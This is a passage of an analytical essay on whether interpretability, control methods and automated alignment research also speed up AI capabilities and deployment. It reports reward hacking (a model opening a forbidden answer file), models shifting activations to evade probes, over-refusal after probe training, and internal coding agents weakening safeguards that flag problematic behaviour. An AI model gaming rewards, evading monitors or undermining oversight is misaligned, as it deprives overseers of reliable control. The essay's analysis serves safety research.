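The complete system made 58% fewer false statements than the original Gemma model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors initially and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of its answer. Most of the gain therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model. Adding the same monitoring and inserted corrections to the original Gemma already reduced its false statements by around 31%.

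Training hardly changed Gemma's general abilities. On ten standard tests, the largest changes were a two-point fall in general knowledge and a one-point rise on hard science questions. The trained model also made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become evasive. The training passes the capability test, but a law firm would find the trained model much easier to rely on.

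Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, applied similar methods to several other faults. One was sycophancy in OLMo, an open model from the research institute Ai2. After preference training, OLMo more often gave up its answer when a user challenged it. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly, although Ai2 had reported that Goodfire could trace some unwanted behaviour to individual examples. Penalizing the model for relying on an internal sycophancy feature kept sycophancy at about its level before preference training and preserved the benchmark gains from that training.

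They also tested cheating by having a model solve number puzzles in an environment containing a file with the answer, which the prompt told it not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon opened the file every time and stopped solving puzzles honestly. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward, the model almost never opened the file and solved 96–98% of the puzzles without it. The puzzles were easier than they looked, because the answer was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, and the researchers counted noticing this as honest.

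The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the model had not trained on. Honest solving rose from 26% to between 48% and 71%, depending on the version. The original model had peeked 30% of the time, so giving up peeking could have raised honest solving to 56% at most. The best version must also have become better at the puzzles, or at persisting with them. It gained that skill through reinforcement learning, but the same training without the probe taught the model to cheat.

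A medical example shows a clearer gain in capability. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. In the training images, every patient with the condition also had a chest drain, a common treatment. The classifier learned to look for the drain, and was right only 33.3% of the time on the group of patients it handled worst. Training on balanced images raised this to 56.0%. A language model then picked out internal features that looked like misleading cues, without any labels for drains. Several versions of the classifier trained to ignore those features matched or beat 56.0%. These figures are rough because each group had only 25 test patients. Still, a hospital would regard the repaired classifier as more capable as well as safer.

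Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* promises that the same technique will improve alignment and let models learn from fewer examples. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang will learn some mathematics and also start talking like a pirate. If developers can see both lessons in the proposed update, they can keep the mathematics and discard the slang. Although the essay denies that Goodfire wants to build AI that improves itself, better control over what a model learns from each example would be just as useful to a capabilities team. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* already advertises a materials design model that produced about 30% more viable candidates after receiving feedback from its own internals.

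### Whether training spoils the check

Many safety researchers object to this use of interpretability. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting lies, the model may have learned to lie in a way the probe can't detect. Writers on LessWrong call this kind of training the "most forbidden technique". In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum debate about the company's plans, one participant compared them to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another replied that human compassion seems to work similarly, since just believing that a distant friend is suffering sets off an inner response that people don't usually learn to evade as they age.

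The details of the training matter. Let s be the probe's score for an answer and π the probability that the model gives that answer. In a simplified form, the effect of a penalty on the model's parameters has two parts:

∇E[s] = E[s ∇log π] + E[∇s].

E is an average over answers. ∇ is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest, and training moves in the opposite direction. The first part makes answers with high scores less likely. The second changes the activations behind an answer so that the probe gives it a lower score, even if the answer stays the same. Developers can remove the second part by using the score only as a reward.

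Fel and colleagues compared the two methods on small models trained to give fewer harmful answers. They measured how often the original probe scored a harmful answer above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. With both parts, this rate fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on one model it was 0.30, so the probe usually scored the harmless answer higher. When the score was only a reward, the rate stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. A new probe fitted after training worked about as well as the original had at first, so the information was still there in a different form.

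The reward method also reduced harmful answers more, but the models refused 14–20% of safe requests, up from 2% before training. After much longer training, they gave long moral lectures or repeated refusals, which also earned low harm scores.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that even ordinary reward penalties could teach a model to shift its activations away from a probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), however, reports that ordinary probes stayed useful if researchers used preference training or could retrain the probes.

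Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute, but a company can run a slow and thorough inspection before release. Goodfire acknowledges that tools based on the same assumptions may fail together. In an example from *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against a language model that monitored outputs sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate, and vice versa. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, two Goodfire leaders agreed that their methods were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

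Probes can also fail when nobody trains against them. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review of the research, describes a model that learned to cheat at coding during ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 on the same scale, apparently because the model no longer treated cheating as dishonest. A probe fitted to the new behaviour detected it perfectly.

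If interpretability research were paused until governance was in place while capabilities work continued, existing probes would gradually go out of date. Institutions that later took charge of the newer models would inherit tools made for older ones, and would need access to the newer models and people who could refit the probes.

### Reassurance

Even a probe that works can increase risk if people trust it too much. *Representation Engineering* warns in its questionnaire that less worry about deceptive alignment might intensify racing. The same questionnaire offers some reassurance by saying that the field now has "traction on deceptive alignment", which it describes as historically the most intractable way for AI to go rogue.

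In the earlier release example, a reassuring inspection can change the developer's decision. The developer gained 10 if a model worked and lost 100 if it failed, so it released any model with less than about a 9% chance of failure. Suppose it thinks its model has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that will make it fail, and therefore holds it back. If an inspection that catches 70% of such faults and never raises a false alarm then finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.80), or about 7%, and the developer releases the model.

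If the inspection catches only 40% of faults, the chance that a model that passes is faulty is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.80), or about 13%. A developer that knew this would hold the model back, but one that still believed the rate was 70% would release it, with an expected value of about −4.3. The inspection has not changed the model in either case. Supporters of sequencing should worry about the release that follows a correct inspection as well as this one, since a correct inspection also puts controllable AI into use sooner.

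Research on audits suggests that overconfidence is a danger. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, describes pre-deployment audits that caught models engaged in overt sabotage. But the audits needed people to read transcripts of the models' actions, and automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage. A company that relied on automated inspection would therefore be most likely to miss subtle faults, which matter most if a model is deceptive.

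Interpretability also removes more ordinary obstacles to deployment without making models more capable. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pointed out in a 2025 essay that opaque models can't be used for some assessments because the law requires an explanation of each decision. He also proposed using interpretability as an independent test of finished models. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* notes that models nobody understands are harder to use and improve, and riskier to rely on. The January review reports that combining probes with other classifiers greatly reduced both the cost of monitoring and the error rate. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect cheating by AI agents in real time.

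### When to stop publishing

Soares, whose model of serial research time favoured theory, supports interpretability research but doubts that all of it should remain public. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guesses that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if interpretability ever makes a real difference to safety, he expects it to produce serious capability gains first. Researchers would then need to work in private, ideally in a cross-organisation network whose members promise not to use their insights to advance capabilities. He also thinks people should worry about publishing direct capabilities work long before they worry about interpretability.

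One respondent questioned whether a few secret insights would ever solve interpretability. They saw the field as making tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, as happened with cars and programming libraries. They would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. Another respondent worried that under secrecy, cautious researchers would hold back and leave the lead to people who expect alignment to come automatically with capability.

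Other readers thought the record did not yet justify much concern. One had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to capability advances in language models, both from the same laboratory within a few months. Most progress had come from larger models and from engineers trying changes to see what worked. But that reader had heard an argument that this might change, because trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, and researchers may then look to interpretability for ideas.

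H3 is also a small gain, made by a route that could become more important. The 2026 results from Goodfire add cheaper training signals, a better X-ray classifier and more useful candidate materials. However, Goodfire has an interest in reporting such gains, and the language models were far from the frontier. Interpretability still does better than RLHF on the capability test, but its lead is shrinking as people find ways to use it in training.

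Even if the members of Soares's network kept their promises, that would not be enough to sequence alignment research behind governance. They could avoid advancing capabilities and still help their employers find faults, reassure customers and release models. Secrecy could also keep the results from regulators, who need some way to check what companies tell them about their models.

### Which part to hold back

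A regulator could try to allow inspection of a model's internals while restricting the use of internal signals in training. This line is clearer than most in alignment research, because the code and logs would show whether a training run used a probe's score. Supporters of sequencing would also have a reason to accept an exception for inspection, since institutions can't govern models well if they can't examine them.

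In practice, it would be hard to separate using interpretability tools to inspect models from using them to build models. Even without putting a probe in the reward, a developer can inspect a model, find a fault and use that information to change the training data by hand. Companies also buy tools for both uses as a package. Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a platform for learning about models, improving their behaviour and monitoring them in use, with the aim of making them "more principled, aligned, and useful". In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If a leading developer owned the tools, an outside regulator would probably need its cooperation to find out whether it was using them to inspect models or to help build them.

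## Control methods and the decision to release a model

Control methods are safeguards, such as monitoring and access limits, meant to keep a system's use safe even if nobody trusts its aims. One example is the hospital clerk who checks every change the calendar assistant makes. The clerk's checks don't change the assistant's abilities or its aims, which remain unknown.

Control methods look easier to separate from capabilities research than preference training or interpretability, judged by the capability test. A monitor does not train the model, and each time it blocks a harmless action, the model fails to finish a task it would otherwise have finished. Monitoring does help slightly on long jobs, which an agent finishes more often because a clerk who would catch a malicious cancellation will also catch a careless one, but a company that wanted a more capable model would spend its money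 elsewhere.

The deployability test gives nearly the opposite result. Preference training changes a model whether or not anyone uses it, and an interpretability team can learn from a model that is never released. Control methods do very little until somebody wants to use a model, and they matter most when that person has reason to distrust it. They can lower the failure rate to a level the developer will accept, as in the earlier release example, without improving the model itself.

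Control methods leave a gap in the plan to delay alignment research until governance is in place. They don't change a system's goals, so they are not alignment in the narrow sense. If a funder stopped alignment research to keep unreliable models off the market, companies could still sell those models with external safeguards. The product would be slower and more expensive, but a hospital might buy it.

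### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards can also slow AI progress. In September 2026, when several AI leaders were calling for slower development, OpenAI's head Sam Altman wrote that AI should progress more slowly than it could. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes his explanation that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Altman thought slowing down was well worth it.

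Control methods can slow a company's research or speed it up, depending on what the company would have done without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model doubles the pace of research, and that monitoring the model reduces this doubled pace by a tenth, to 1.8 times the original. Monitoring then slows research from 2 to 1.8 if the company would otherwise have used the model unmonitored, but speeds it up from 1 to 1.8 if the company would otherwise have left the model switched off.

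Let q be the probability that the company would have used the model without safeguards. Its expected pace without control methods is 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Control methods therefore speed up research on average if q is below 0.8, and slow it down if q is higher. If the safeguards reduce the pace with the model by a quarter, the break-even point falls to 0.5. If they reduce it by a tenth but the model quadruples the pace of research, the break-even point rises to about 0.87. Control methods are more likely to speed up research when the safeguards reduce the pace less or the model is more useful.

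Altman's remark fits a high q, since he was describing the burden of safeguards on a company that keeps building and using models. Supporters of sequencing assume a low q because they expect companies to hold back models they can't make safe.

### Whether developers would stop

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued for a low q in a 2023 essay addressed to people who want to win the race to AGI. He wrote that the ability to align an AGI could well be the main limit on deploying it, so the developer that solves alignment gains an advantage over its rivals, including those in China.

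Aschenbrenner's reason was that society cares a lot about safety once it pays attention. In February 2020 hardly anyone in America was acting on covid, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. He expected the response to AGI to be just as sudden and probably just as clumsy, but even a clumsy response could block deployment. He doubted that a government or a company's board would allow the release of a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Less extreme failures could also block deployment, because a company can't deploy a model across the economy if it can't stop the model from breaking the law.

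He also thought current methods would not be enough. They depend on people judging a model's work, and people can't reliably judge 100,000 lines of code they don't understand. Developers might therefore be unsure until very late whether their systems were safe, and he did not expect the public to accept "probably" as an answer. He wanted a solution clear enough for experts to agree that it worked.

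Aschenbrenner wanted alignment to open the way to deployment, which is what supporters of sequencing fear. If he is right, alignment research is very valuable to every competitor, and a country that held it back alone would expect to lose. Some critics of alignment work held the same view in 2026. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) describes a dispute over whether people should do "prosaic" alignment, which works with today's kinds of models and training. The critics also argue that this work makes an early, alarming failure less likely, and that such a failure might lead the world to pause.

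In *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), Halberstadt calls it naive to think that companies would have to slow down if they lacked good alignment methods, because too much money depends on releasing models. He expects companies to find crude tricks that appear to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. On this view, withholding good alignment methods would lead to releases with worse ones.

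The commenter who wanted to judge each kind of safety work by whether it helps or reassures people seeking power applied similar reasoning to control methods in a reply to the alignment-trap argument. The commenter considered control less of a problem than alignment on both counts, and expected many developers to worry too little about scheming, where an AI system hides aims of its own, to slow down much even without control methods. If so, control would add little to the race.

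The commenter did not explain why control would help power-seekers less. One possible reason is that a ruler with a fully loyal system can dismiss his officials, whereas a ruler whose system needs watching still depends on the people who watch it, and they can refuse orders or leak information. This check on the ruler would weaken if other AI systems did the watching.

Two other participants in the discussion also doubted that missing safeguards would stop anyone. One thought that OpenAI, at least, would expand capabilities about as fast as it could regardless. The other, when asked how far unsolved problems of obedience keep people from building more powerful AI, leaned towards "not much" and cited the whole history of the field.

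The public record up to the middle of 2026 mostly supports the doubters. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people don't tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". For example, xAI received a military contract just after its chatbot's public breakdown. However, the commenter made an exception for a world with extremely obvious evidence of scheming, and Aschenbrenner was writing about systems far more powerful than any that existed at the time. Both allowed that developers might become more cautious as the danger became clearer.

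### Why evaluators thought the risk was low

Anthropic uses its risk reports to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and outside reviews of these reports help show how much its safeguards contribute to safety. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by its deployed models to be very low but "not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as a security blog noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

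Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. Several are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are about control, and Anthropic's confidence in those depends on the kind of misalignment. It considers safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it already knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain contexts. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows, even though this is where trust would be most misplaced and control methods are supposed to work without trust in a model's aims.

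Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

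METR had already reached a similar conclusion about a different risk, that a model might automate research and development in some field. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already released, because evidence beyond Anthropic's showed that the model could not do such work. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

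These reviews are some evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction that doubt would prevent deployment. Anthropic sold a model whose safety case its own reviewer found inadequate, though the reviewer still agreed that the risk was very low. The reviews also suggest that withholding control methods would not have changed the danger from misalignment much up to July 2026, because the models were too weak to do catastrophic harm.

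Misuse by customers is a separate risk because even a well-behaved model can help with a dangerous request. Here too, a company's belief in its safeguards can affect a release more than the safeguards themselves. The security blog reports that Anthropic revised its rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

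A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause serious harm, but this argument fails once models become strong enough. The developer must then rely on alignment or control, or withhold the model. Control methods should therefore matter more to release decisions with each new generation of models. This may already be happening with automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

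### Models that stay inside the company

Later that month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

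The best evidence so far that poor control can delay a release comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. They compete with each other for customers, yet missing safeguards seem to be slowing them down. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. If developers do withhold a model for lack of control methods, better methods will bring its release forward.

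This evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous and a strong belief among staff is not a company decision. Several employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anthropic has also loosened its written commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. This flexibility also lets a company release a model soon after holding it back.

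A model kept from the public can still be in use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. According to Mills, unreleased models were also responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In its August report, the company judged that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of its models than through customers' use. In July, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model.

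Internal use also helps to produce the next model. A separate assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic had said publicly that the factor was not yet 2. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have little way of checking how much withholding a model slows work on the next one.

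The lack of adequate safeguards seems to slow sales, but there is much less sign that it slows development. The two are connected, because a company that can't sell its best model has less money to train the next one. But some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling products for science or business that draw on them, which would weaken this link.

This kind of delay serves the aims of sequencing poorly. It gives institutions some time by keeping powerful AI from armies and other buyers for a while. But it leaves the strongest systems with the executives of a few companies, as in the story of Onus, and governments may know little about what those systems can do. Calvin also complained that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy has no binding rules on internal deployment. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing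 models before public release does not manage risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before then.

The value of q probably differs between internal use and public release. Companies already use their strongest models internally while admitting that safeguards are incomplete, so q is high for internal use, and stricter monitoring would mostly slow the companies down, as Altman said. For public release of the same models, q now looks lower, and better safeguards would speed up release. A supporter of sequencing would therefore want control methods to improve inside the companies but not in the products they sell.

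That would be hard to arrange, because much of the same monitoring can serve both purposes. The monitoring also provides records that regulators and outside evaluators need. METR staff tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic in March 2026 and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Governments that want to oversee internal use have good reason to ask for fixes. But once a company can safely monitor its strongest model in internal use, it loses one of its main reasons for withholding the model from customers.

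## AI systems that do alignment research

A company that can safely use its strongest model in-house can have it do research, including alignment research. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* says the company is building an automated AI researcher partly because the same system could work on safety and alignment. When people do the research, moving effort from one field to another requires hiring or retraining specialists, and some would quit rather than retrain. A company can redirect a general-purpose model just by changing its instructions. The split between alignment and capabilities research then depends on how the company allocates its computing power, as well as on its researchers' methods.

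The September report includes an example of how fast that allocation can change. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

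A policy that stopped agents from working on alignment but left other development alone could have a similar effect. If a company devoted 20% of its agents' work to alignment and 80% to capabilities, and then moved 85% of the freed labour to capabilities, its capabilities work would grow by about a fifth, from 80 units to 97. Christiano guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%. At that rate, the extra work would speed up progress by about 6%, though his guess was about people, and agents may add more or less. Holding back alignment research in this way would leave governments with less time to build institutions, when the purpose of sequencing is to give them more.

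### How much research AI already does

By September, OpenAI thought it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, from November, estimates how often coding agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

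EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures may overstate how much the models have improved. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If a team gave its agents only these two jobs and raised the share of monitoring from 10% to 40%, its overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% with no change in the model.

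Agents also still depend on people for direction. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", output that looks finished but is of poor quality. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

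Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but the finding did not come from a controlled experiment.

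METR's tests of public models also point to fast progress in abilities relevant to AI R&D. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Most of these measurements cover AI research as a whole, so they don't show whether alignment research is keeping up. OpenAI, however, tracks where its researchers direct their effort. Between January and September, contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77%, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. The company attributes this to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident in July. The incident therefore seems to have shifted a good deal of effort towards alignment within months, and a company under commercial pressure could shift it back just as quickly.

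### Research that is hard to check

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is most frightened by a scenario in which companies use huge amounts of fast AI labour to make models more capable, while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Sequencing alignment research behind governance would create this situation on purpose unless it also held back automated capabilities research.

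Carlsmith also wants to automate alignment research. His target is AI that safely does every intellectual task in the field at least as well as the top human experts. Following Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He argues that anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, because it is no harder, and could then use it to do the rest of the work much faster.

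The main difficulty he examines is judging the results. Tasks with a number to raise, such as a benchmark score, are the easiest to check. Much alignment research is more like ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But some of it is conceptual, and often people can check a conceptual argument only by thinking about it. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. They usually have reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they may not have reason to believe this of an AI system.

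Errors in AI-generated research are easier to find when the results can be checked reliably, as in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A similar mistake in an argument about whether an AI system would keep its goals after years of reflection could go unnoticed for much longer.

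Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first. Large numbers of automated researchers could test methods for overseeing AI and detecting deception, and people could then use the best methods to check conceptual work. He is somewhat reassured that the same evaluation problems slow capabilities research, which gives companies a reason to solve them. But he worries that the solutions may come too late, or that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than anything companies need to evaluate for their own purposes.

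One forum commenter was more hopeful about alignment, expecting future models to do well at tasks that take hours and badly at tasks that take months. The commenter thought this would hamper capabilities research more than alignment research, since many areas of alignment can make progress with short tasks. If so, alignment research might be automated at about the same time as capabilities research, or even earlier. OpenAI's figures show success rates falling as tasks get longer, which fits the commenter's expectation, but they do not compare the two fields.

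Checking matters even more when the agents might interfere with the safety work. EconoTimes describes an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An alignment team that uses agents like these has to control them or align them first. If the team succeeds well enough to trust an agent with research that nobody can check, the company can probably trust it with legal, financial or military work that nobody can check, so an alignment MVP would be among the most deployable products a company could have.

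### Speeding up only the skills alignment needs

Some researchers want to train models in the skills that alignment research needs and that companies might otherwise neglect. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for this in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. By deference, they mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. They would much prefer to have more time, but think deference is probably the best option if development is very rushed.

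Greenblatt and Stastny would hand safety work over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. The work requires good judgment on messy conceptual questions and on strategic questions where feedback is rare or absent. Companies have commercial reasons to make models follow instructions on short tasks that people can check, so Greenblatt and Stastny want extra effort to go into the other abilities the work requires. They want models to become good enough at safety work before reaching more dangerous levels of general ability.

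A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that models will become dangerously capable in 24 months and good enough at safety work in 30. If special training brings the safety skills forward by *a* months and, as a side effect, brings the danger forward by *b* months, the time between the two is

(24 − b) − (30 − a) = a − b − 6.

The plan succeeds only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than six months. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, automated safety researchers have two months to work before models become dangerous. If *b* is 5 instead, models become dangerous a month before the researchers are ready. In either case, legislators and diplomats lose *b* months.

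Greenblatt and Stastny concede that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. They see little reason to work on making AI more useful in general, which would clearly speed up progress. But they expect a small lead to be valuable. They guess that if the handover starts well, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. In a scenario from a related forum argument for early handover, a rival is three months away from runaway self-improvement and 25 to 125 years' worth of research remains, so the systems would have to work at 100 to 500 times the normal pace. People would slow the work down if they had to follow and approve each step.

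In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai proposes improving a different skill, strategy. If AI systems were better strategists, they might recognise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, is too dangerous, and help people arrange a global pause. Dai had earlier hoped to improve AI's philosophical competence, but thinks strategy may be easier because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and because models can build on simpler strategic skills that are easier to train.

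Strategic competence would help governance more than the other skills in this debate, so supporters of sequencing might favor it. But Dai's plan needs near-human AI that is already aligned. If the AI is misaligned, better strategy could help it take over. Some alignment work would therefore have to come before the governance it was supposed to wait for. One reader expected strategic competence to rise with general ability anyway, in which case special training would add little. Another pointed out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack a way to coordinate the world.

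### The case against, and the replies

Later in 2026, a critic on LessWrong argued against speeding up these skills because the weaknesses that make models poor at alignment research also limit their AI research. According to the critic, models reason badly about messy concepts and are unreliable when there is no clear answer to check against. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* also describes the two fields as converging, but treats this as a shared interest. It argues that if slop is more likely than scheming to lead to disaster, alignment and capabilities researchers both want to get rid of it.

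The critic also worried that even if a technique improved only philosophy at first, a company could apply it to other subjects. Telling a model to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, helped inspire today's reasoning models. Training on logic problems has improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Faster progress would also leave less time to campaign for a pause or to develop ways to verify how countries use their computing power. AI can't speed up this work much, because better models don't make Congress pass bills faster.

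The critic thinks the extra skill might not even make a handover possible. Current models can be sycophantic and dishonest, and nobody should hand over research to a skilled system they can't trust. Trustworthiness may therefore limit a handover more than research skill does, and research skill may improve anyway as models become more capable.

The most detailed reply came from a researcher who had worked on a decision theory dataset for language models. The respondent had learned from capabilities researchers that training on one kind of task usually doesn't help much with others, except in a few cases such as longer reasoning and instruction-following. When the respondent suggested philosophy datasets to them, they often said the data was too remote from what customers do to help much. The respondent agreed that new techniques tend to spread, and preferred to work on data, such as recordings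 of philosophers' discussions or instructions for grading arguments.

Training can improve a model in one area without improving it in others that use many of the same skills. For example, one of the last speakers of Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving their debates in English, even though both draw on mostly the same skills. Something similar may have happened with decision theory. Older Claude models sometimes justified a choice with statements like "0>1", although the respondent did not remember them making such bad mistakes in ordinary mathematics. A little training might teach a model to apply the mathematics it already knows to a new subject without making it better at mathematics.

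Some philosophy also seems useless for engineering. A model that reasons better about what people ought to value, or about the foundations of decision theory, has not necessarily learned anything that helps it predict the result of a training run. The respondent thought creativity in AI research would come instead from training on tasks where a computer can check the answers, because developers can let a model make a billion attempts and reward the one that contains a clever new idea. In philosophy, they would struggle to tell that attempt from a confused one, and might train the model to fool its graders.

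The respondent's other main argument was that companies already work so hard on coding and AI research that outsiders can add little. The critic had anticipated this, objecting that if outsiders can easily improve messy reasoning, and messy reasoning helps capabilities, it is odd to claim that they can't affect capabilities. The respondent avoided the contradiction by denying that the two overlap much, so the argument depends on how much training in messy reasoning carries over to capabilities.

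The respondent was more worried about skills that would help AI take over but companies have little reason to train, such as finding flaws in control schemes. Because nobody else is working on these skills, an outsider's work could make a large difference. Dai's strategic competence seems closer to them than moral philosophy does, so the projects least likely to speed up AI research are not necessarily the safest.

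### How an experiment could settle it

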